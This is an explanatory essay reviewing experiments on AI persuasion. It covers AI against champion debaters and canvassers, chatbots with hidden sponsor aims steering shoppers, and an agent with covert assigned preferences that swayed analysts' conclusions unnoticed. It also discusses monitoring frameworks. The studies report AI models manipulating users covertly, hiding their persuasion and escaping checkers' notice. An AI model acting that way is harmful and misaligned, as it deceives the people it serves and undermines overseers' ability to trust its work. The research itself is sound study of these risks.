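Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. They published their plans for all four experiments before collecting data. In the first three, people discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them all to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the team's earlier work on training models to persuade.

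The researchers worked harder than usual to find good human persuaders. To identify talented amateurs, they ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed in 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. A British fundraising firm supplied 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

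| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople (132) | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 | 4 days' notice, plus the tournament itself | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

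The four best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging £8 or more per conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The debaters chose the ten policy positions by voting for the ones they expected to argue best.

The AI's effect was about 12.9 percentage points. Its lead over the debaters (4.6 points) was larger than the debaters' lead over ordinary people (3.6 points). The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because raising money in person is a different skill from arguing about policy in writing.

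Group averages could hide an exceptional individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best of these 318 estimates was 9.9 pp, compared with an average of 13.9 pp for the AI in those experiments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a typical debater had about 18 conversations. That is too few to measure one person precisely, so the statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's. But chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as good as the AI, so there is no sign that any individual was more persuasive than the AI.

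The researchers estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of these groups would beat the AI. That estimate assumes that skill follows a bell curve within each group. If a few people are far more persuasive than a bell curve would allow, experiments with a few dozen professionals would probably miss them.

The AI led on all ten policy questions and in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined. Its lead was about 9 percentage points among people who started out relatively opposed to the position, and about 4 among those who started out relatively favourable. Part of this difference may be due to the scale, since someone who already agrees strongly can't move much further up it.

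### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. Exposure to AI systems that surpass the best humans has made people better at board games, so the same might happen with persuasion. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their earlier conversations, see how much each one had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

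After training, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 pp in the first experiment to 4.1 pp. (The table gives a lead of 4.6 pp because it uses the AI's average over three experiments, which was lower than its average in the first.) Longer training might help more, since eight hours is a short time to change a style of arguing that took years to learn.

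The other attempt was to slow down the AI. The debaters took about 95 seconds to send a reply of 54 words, while the AI replied in less than a second with 294 words. Over six replies, the AI wrote nearly 1,800 words and the debater a little over 300. The researchers gave some of the AI persuaders a word target and a delay, which brought them to 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. Their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 pp (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

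So at the same length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Without those limits, it won by writing more. In practice an AI doesn't need to type slowly, so the unlimited version is the right test of what AI can do in a text chat. The advantage might not carry over to speech, which these experiments did not test. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking, but people speak at around 150 words a minute and can't follow speech that is much faster, so an AI could not outpace a good human talker in the same way.

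The software also slowed the humans down. To keep out text written by AI, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so debaters who had spent hours preparing had to retype everything. They couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply, either. In a real text campaign, a person with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap.

### Why writing more helps

Hackenburg and colleagues think that writing more helps because longer messages contain more checkable claims. The unlimited AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit is logarithmic, so each doubling of claims, whether from 10 to 20 or from 20 to 40, goes with the same gain in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers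 found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

People's impressions of the slowed AI fit this account. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell about half as much.

An R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence with 13 data points than with hundreds. The researchers also did not randomly assign how many claims persuaders made, so something else that goes with making many claims could explain part of the correlation. The results for the coached debaters don't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which persuasiveness depends only on the number of claims. Coaching raised their number of claims by 1.6, or 54%, to between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was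 no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they were doing something else that the AI was not.

The earlier debates between humans and GPT-4 fit the theory better. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents. Without personal information about its opponents, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than the humans.

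Liu and colleagues have a different explanation for the AI's success in their quiz. Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", which appeared to explain some of its lead. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did, and controlling for them did not reduce the AI's lead. The difference may come from the tasks. Someone choosing between two answers to a trivia question has little to go on except how sure the persuader sounds, while there is much more to say about a government policy.

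These experiments offer little support for the common suggestion that people have an advantage in stories and empathy, at least in text. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI was still ahead by 6.0 percentage points.

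More claims might persuade more people because each one adds a little to the case. A persuader who makes many claims is also more likely to hit on one that matters to the reader. Or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. If success depends mostly on finding the right argument, a future AI that understood its reader better could persuade with far fewer words, but that understanding would help much less if people are impressed by quantity.

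### People barely noticed the false claims

The persuadees were bad at telling when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with persuadees' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Persuadees' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate.

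This seems to conflict with the quiz, in which people trusted Claude less after it argued for an answer they were confident was wrong. But those people could check Claude's argument against what they already knew. Someone who reads 37 claims about British policy in a quarter of an hour can check very few of them, especially during the conversation. If both results hold up, an AI could mislead people for longest about subjects they know little about. People make many decisions at work and with their money on such subjects, although at work they often have time to check with a colleague.

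### Asking for money

A persuader who is good at changing opinions may not be good at changing behaviour. Earlier research by some of the same people found that the two effects can be uncorrelated, and that information-heavy conversations were less effective at producing political action. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave the AI a different instruction and task in the fourth experiment.

The opponents were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier experiments. Its instructions were to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. Each person talked with a canvasser, with Claude or with an AI that discussed something unrelated, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

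Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. That makes Claude about three times as effective, although the canvassers' figure is uncertain (confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6 pence). People also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. This experiment did not include a slowed-down version of the AI, so it is unclear whether Claude would still have raised more than the canvassers with short messages.

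Claude's lead came mostly from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with a canvasser, while donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. A charity wants to raise the total, so either kind of increase helps. But the 6-point difference would be more relevant for an AI that needed people to take a yes-or-no action, such as opening a door or signing a form.

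The money also came from a small bonus that people had just received for taking part in a survey. The same persuader might not be able to talk someone into giving £1,000 from their savings, which they would miss and might want to discuss with their family first. Most people also already approve of small donations to well-known charities, so the experiment shows that AI can get people to act on a cause they probably liked, but doesn't show that it can get them to do things they would object to.

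### What remained after ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again for a follow-up they had not preregistered, and only some replied. Among the 2,782 who rated their views again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

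| | Straight after the conversation | At the follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI thus kept about 14% of its effect. In the same team's earlier experiments, GPT-4o kept roughly 40% of its effect after a month. An effect therefore seems to fade quickly in the first weeks and more slowly afterwards, although the models and questions differed.

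The remaining 1.9 pp is small, but it is some evidence that the original effect was real. If people had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, there would be little reason for any of it to last for months. It also counts against the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people with text, because views formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

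By contrast, the effect on donations did not detectably last. About four and a half months later, people from the fourth experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither those who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. This would not matter for a plan that needed each person to act only once, soon after the conversation, but a plan that depended on lasting support would require the AI to talk to the same people repeatedly. It is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would get tired of them, as the quiz takers seemed to.

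### What "superhuman" can mean here

AI has clearly passed the median professional, the second level on Linch's scale, at raising small donations in a text chat, although the canvassers were not working in person. It is harder to say whether AI has reached the third level, that of the best humans. World champion debaters are among the best at winning over judges in a set format, but that doesn't make them the best at changing a stranger's mind in private.

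The human persuaders also included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such people might do better. A car salesman, for example, relies on watching the customer's face and knowing when to stop talking, but in these experiments he would have been typing to someone he couldn't see. But studies the researchers cite found that video is only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages, and that skilled listening in a video conversation has no detectable effect on persuasion. Those results make it less likely that humans would regain a large lead just by being seen and heard.

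The lack of any prior relationship may be a more serious limit. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, but many important decisions involve someone the person already knows and trusts. Text messages from friends can be unusually effective, and the experiments provide no evidence that an AI stranger could outdo a friend, a doctor or a boss. This limit could matter less if people come to regard an AI as a friend, but the experiments don't test that either.

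Finally, the participants had signed up for paid surveys. This applied whether they talked to a human or the AI, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair. But both would probably have smaller effects on people who were free to ignore them, and the drop might be larger for the AI's long messages than for a debater's short ones. This is one reason why a lead in the laboratory may not produce much influence outside it.

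It is therefore fair to call AI persuasion "superhuman" in one setting, a text conversation between strangers with no limit on message length, but not yet in general. The word can also make the effect sound larger than it is. On average, someone who rated a policy at 45 out of 100 before talking to the AI would have rated it at about 58 afterwards and about 47 ten months later. No group of humans did as well, but the AI is still far from being able to persuade anyone of anything.

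## Can an AI steer people who take it for a neutral helper?

The persuaders in these contests argued for a position, and the people they talked to could see that. But most people open a chatbot for help, such as choosing a boiler or analysing some data, and don't expect it to favour a particular choice. If a sponsor's instructions or a flaw in its training give it an aim, it can pursue that aim through the help it gives.

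Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to replace her old gas boiler, and the company behind the chatbot wants her to buy a certain heat pump. The chatbot can steer her towards the pump without arguing for it. It can offer the pump alongside two plainly unsuitable options. It can mention the pump's low running costs but not the new radiators she would need. It can compare costs over fifteen years instead of five, because the pump is cheaper only in the long run. Everything it tells her may be true, and she could find out what it left out only by doing the research she had asked it to do.

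A shopper who takes a chatbot for a neutral helper would be more wary of the same advice from a salesman, because she knows he wants the sale. He would also have to draw her out about her budget and her worries, which she tells the chatbot without being asked. But the chatbot's influence depends on her trust. If it pushes too hard, users may notice that it is steering them, and if it often gives bad advice, they will stop using it.

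### Hidden aims in money and personal matters

In an experiment published in *PNAS* in 2026, Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss decisions with one of three AI assistants. Some decisions were financial, such as purchases, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. One assistant was neutral, one had a hidden aim of steering people towards options that were bad for them, and one had the same hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics to use. The researchers recorded how often people's preferences moved towards the harmful options.

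| Assistant | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Many people moved towards a harmful option even with the neutral assistant, so the effect of the hidden aim is the difference between the rows, about 27 percentage points for financial decisions and 30 for emotional ones. The tactics did not increase this effect. Each group had fewer than 80 people, and how people rate options in an experiment is easier to influence than how they spend their own money.

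Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar design on a much larger scale, and counted manipulative tactics separately from their results. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations of at least five exchanges about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation while pursuing the goal. The comparison distinguishes the model's ability to manipulate on request from its tendency to do so when it simply has a goal.

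The model used manipulative tactics when instructed to, and changed both people's beliefs and their behaviour. The results differed between the three topics, and differed significantly between the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result from one topic or country may not hold in another. This is a problem for nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion, most of which comes from British and American adults discussing politics.

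Their measure of success also counts people whom the model persuaded with good reasons. It can therefore show that a model with a covert goal influenced people, but not how much of that influence came from manipulation.

### Promoting books in a shopping conversation

Steering is easier to measure in shopping, because people end up choosing something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because these were selected at random, they were on average no better or worse than the others, and people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

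Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot either showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, or was told to persuade people to choose them. In one further version, the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored books, and in another they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

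| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero, and they account for most of the zeros. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were right about the books 80.1% of the time.

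Placement alone did little, so nearly all of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. The five models were about equally effective, which suggests that this skill is common among leading systems and doesn't depend on one company's training.

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Compared with the search page, the persuading chatbot produced about 39 extra choices of sponsored books per hundred people, and the concealed version produced about 18. The detection score fell by a similar proportion, from 17.9% to 9.5%, so in both versions roughly one person detected the promotion for every two extra choices. An AI that could approach only a few people would do better to hide its persuasion, but one that needed a given number of successes would gain little from hiding it. The result might be different for a model trained to conceal its aims, since these chatbots were only instructed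 to do so.

The stakes were very low, so most people had little reason to resist a suggestion. About two thirds of participants swapped their book for a dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took two dollars. But those who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept their books about as often as the others, so they don't seem to have felt stuck with something they didn't want. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book now gave it up.

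### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Professionals signing off a report might be much harder to steer than people choosing a free e-book, who have no special knowledge and little to lose. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the AI does the work and the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) recruited 50 people who work with causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate cause from coincidence. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, powered by the model Claude Opus 4.8. The data described an invented farming cooperative that subsidises an advice service for its members. Participants had to write a report estimating how much the service raised productivity and recommending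 whether to extend it to all farms or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% before it would extend the service.

The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. For every analyst and every choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It was not allowed to distort the data, and it had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian press account, gives the result for each choice.

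| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or per hectare | 92% |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjust the levels for other differences, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

On average, 86% of analysts chose the option their agent favoured, where chance would give 50%. If that rate is the same whichever option the agent favours, 86% of the analysts whose agents favoured a given option would choose it, compared with 14% of those whose agents favoured the other. The difference is 72 percentage points, which was also the researchers' main estimate.

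The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of these analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change.

Some analysts did choose a side before the agent spoke, and they were also easy to sway. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. These figures rest on few cases. If the agent spoke first in 77% of 200 decisions, the analyst could have chosen first in at most 46, and the agent would have disagreed in only about half of those. The difference is still too large to put down to chance.

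None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences. In their written justifications, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet most recalled their decisions accurately. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI won't reveal how much it influenced them.

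### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent had less influence on the recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article on the study, points out that the result depends on the analysis. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the agent had no influence, was 0.037 without adjustments but 0.069 in the main analysis, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Both come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. When writing their recommendation, the analysts already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so the agent's opinion could affect their decision less.

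But the earlier choices had helped produce that estimate. Suppose the advice service leads farms to buy more fertiliser. Yield per hectare might then rise by 5%, while yield per unit of cost rises by only 2%. Both figures are correct, but with a threshold of 3% to 4%, the analyst would recommend extending the service based on the first and ending it based on the second. An agent that wants the service extended can therefore persuade the analyst to measure yield per hectare, without arguing about the recommendation itself.

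Herdağdelen and colleagues found signs of this. They could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the four coin tosses alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This result is what one would expect if the choices affected the estimate, but they had not planned the analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an AI could steer a professional's conclusions without lying. It has several limits.

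- No human adviser made the same one-sided case, so the study can't show that AI is better at this than a confident colleague would be.
- Both options were always defensible, so the analysts lost little by agreeing. They might have resisted a lean towards something clearly wrong, and the agent's instructions prevented it from trying.
- The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis.
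- The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

TecnoAndroid also objects that following a sound argument is not the same as giving up one's judgement. That is fair about any single choice, but if the analysts had weighed the two options independently, a coin toss should not have decided most of the results. The researchers could not tell whether people were convinced or simply went along with the agent, though the difference would hardly matter if an AI needed someone to sign a report.

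### Would a checker notice?

Organisations often rely on an expert's signature to show that somebody has checked the work. A checker who looks for mistakes will probably catch false statements and faulty code at least some of the time. In the farming study, though, there was no mistake to find. The calculations could be correct and every choice reasonable, even though all the choices favoured the same conclusion.

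More expertise may not protect people from being steered. According to IT之家, research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The study had only 50 participants and could easily have missed a moderate protective effect, so it is weak evidence that none exists. An older experiment described by The Transmitter had a similar result. Researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices, and the agents' judgements followed those prices as closely as undergraduates' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

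Higher stakes may not protect people much either. TecnoAndroid reports five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI offered wrong suggestions, fewer people said they didn't know. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

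People learn to distrust an adviser by catching its errors. In the quiz described earlier, participants followed Claude less after it had argued for an answer they were confident was wrong. People rarely catch errors in judgement calls, because nobody finds out later that the other option was correct. The agent may also earn trust by being useful. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 11 further analysts in the farming study chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors. But a user who sees results like these has good reason to rely on the agent.

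A checker who took no part in the conversation is in a better position because she hasn't heard the agent's case. She can ask why the report measures yield per hectare, and she could also have all the versions calculated. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 analyses, which an agent could run in minutes. If nine favour extending the service and seven favour ending it, the data clearly don't settle the matter. But this check covers only the choices on the list, and if the agent writes the list, it can leave one out.

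A second AI may be a less useful check than a second person. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned preferences, it made the same five decisions in 91% of runs. Ten teams using this model could reach the same conclusion and appear to have confirmed it independently. The same could happen in AI safety research, where AI agents already run experiments and people are supposed to check their conclusions. A model would then influence the evidence people use to decide whether to trust it.

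### Labels, warnings and corrections

The obvious remedy is to tell people about the AI's aim. In the book experiment, a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered the share who chose one from 61.2% to 55.5%. This drop could be due to chance, but labels may still have an effect. Given the uncertainty in the two figures, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Even a 12-point drop would leave most of the persuasion in place.

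Labels did make people more aware, roughly doubling the detection score to 35.1%. That is still surprisingly low, given that every promoted book was labeled. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have connected a book's sponsorship with bias in the chatbot. People may also have noticed and not minded. A label gives them a reason to doubt a recommendation, but it doesn't show them which other book they would enjoy more, and the chatbot's description may still sound appealing.

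Corrections that address the content seem to work better. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version of the model without its safety training raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had very similar effects. People rated the model that argued for the conspiracy more favourably and came away trusting AI more.

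A second conversation, in which the model corrected what it had told the participants, reversed their new beliefs. But someone has to know that a correction is needed, which is hard if nobody noticed that the model's advice had influenced them. The participants had also started out unsure and had held their new beliefs only briefly. People who have told their friends about a theory, or acted on it, may be slower to give it up.

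Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. In the British experiments on policy, however, false claims gave no advantage, probably because there are plenty of true arguments on either side of a question like road charges, but few for a false conspiracy theory. A truthfulness rule would therefore protect people from being talked into falsehoods, but it wouldn't have changed the farming study, whose agent had already been told to be honest.

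For judgement calls, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that the agent make the best case for both options, or ask for the expert's view before offering its own. Turner thinks users could get some of this now by giving the agent standing instructions to state its choices explicitly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These ideas are sensible and easy to try, but the study did not test them. Asking for the expert's view first may not be enough, since 60% switched after taking a side. Standing instructions work only if the agent follows them in good faith, which an AI with a hidden aim might not do.

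### What developers measure

AI companies disagree about whether to track manipulation as a danger. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that would require extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Akbulut and colleagues developed the tests behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, and Google judged that the model was below the threshold.

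OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original framework, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, and defined the most serious level as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. The revised framework concentrates on severe harms that are sudden or can't be undone. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk of persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

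That decision has some merit. Harm from persuasion usually builds up over many conversations, and a company can withdraw or change a model when problems appear, as OpenAI did with its flattering update of GPT-4o. But somebody has to notice the problems first, and the people in these experiments mostly didn't notice they were being steered. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies have signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, so OpenAI has a reason to keep measuring it.

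Google's threshold is also designed for cases where a person misuses a model. Its tests give the model a covert goal to see what it can achieve, so they can't show whether a model has acquired a goal of its own. They might also miss the kind of influence in the farming study, where the agent used no deception and most analysts had no settled belief for it to change. A developer could test for that influence by repeating the study's coin toss with each new model. The study took 50 analysts about an hour each.

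## Why is so little AI persuasion visible outside experiments?

If AI systems can out-argue champion debaters and influence analysts without their suspecting it, campaigns, sellers and intelligence services should already be getting results from them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for such results two weeks after the American midterm elections of November 2026. He found hardly any, and concluded that persuasion in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the world. He looked only at politics and social media, not at other routes to influence, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

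Linch had described the same mismatch in October. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability lies between the median person's and the median professional's, although the experiments alone would put it at the professional level or above. The guess covers all the abilities on Linch's scale, not just winning arguments. Linch is moderately uncertain about it and bases it more on a general impression of how little AI persuasion is going on than on the experiments. To judge whether it is right, we need to know what we should expect to see if AI systems were as good as professionals.

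### The midterms and foreign propaganda

Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. That is more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). In one ad, a Trojan horse carries several well-known Democrats into Michigan. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists and analysts interviewed for NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) didn't think the ads had made much difference. One voter remembered only that the ads he saw had seemed clearly fake.

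Tadepalli also argues that if AI ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because so many things affect an election that a four-point polling error could easily hide a real half-point gain from AI. The polls would also already include anyone the ads had persuaded earlier.

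The ads are a poor test of AI's persuasive skill. AI made the pictures, but campaign staff presumably chose the message, and viewers could not argue with it. In the large British study of 19 models, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single static message, depending on the model, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) by Oxford researcher Felix Simon.

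Text messages come closer to what the experiments measured. A few campaigns used chatbots to discuss policy with voters by text. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the aim as hearing from more voters and only sometimes persuading them. In one campaign Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more.

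Suppose every one of those replies led to a full conversation with the same effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their experiments, 12.9 points out of 100. The average shift across all the targeted voters would be 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points, which is too small for any poll to detect. So we should expect roughly the campaign's disappointing result even if its chatbot was as persuasive as the ones in the experiments. The result shows that texting strangers is a bad way to use a chatbot's persuasive skill, but we can't infer from it how skilled the chatbot was.

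Intelligence services have had little success either, as far as anyone can tell. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China and Iran that use ChatGPT for propaganda. The first report rated five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far propaganda spreads beyond the accounts that post it. None scored above 2, meaning that none attracted much attention from real users. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

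However, that first report is from 2024, so it describes what people did with models much weaker than those that beat the debaters. In Tadepalli's more recent example, the Midas Project uncovered a network of hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject. That seems plausible, but he bases it on impression rather than measurement.

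### What it costs to persuade a voter

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: people must first receive a message and then accept it. Laboratory experiments measure the second step, because researchers pay participants to complete the first. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

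In December 2024, about 5,200 Americans either watched a video or talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. In the three-minute video, which researchers chose because it had worked unusually well in earlier research, a teacher explained why he supported the policy. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points compared with a control group, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. Telling people that they were talking to an AI made no difference. In a second experiment on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

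The cost of gaining one supporter is the cost of reaching a person divided by the lasting effect on that person. If a conversation costs $2 and raises support by 5 percentage points, 20 conversations produce one extra supporter for $40. To measure what conversations cost, Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then with an offer of $1 to anyone who talked to it. They also calculated the cost on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

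| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per extra supporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unskippable YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey-takers on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot is cheaper on these figures, but that result depends almost entirely on the third column. Someone waiting for a YouTube video pays less attention to an ad than someone shown it in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the ad's experimental effect would remain outside the experiment. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

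At these prices, the ad costs $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives. That is $100 if 1% survives, and about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. Ads become cheaper than any of the chatbots once a little over 2% of their effect survives. The assumption that the chatbot keeps its full effect is reasonable on Prolific, where conditions would match the experiment, but less reasonable on Meta, where the transcripts showed that people were less willing to engage.

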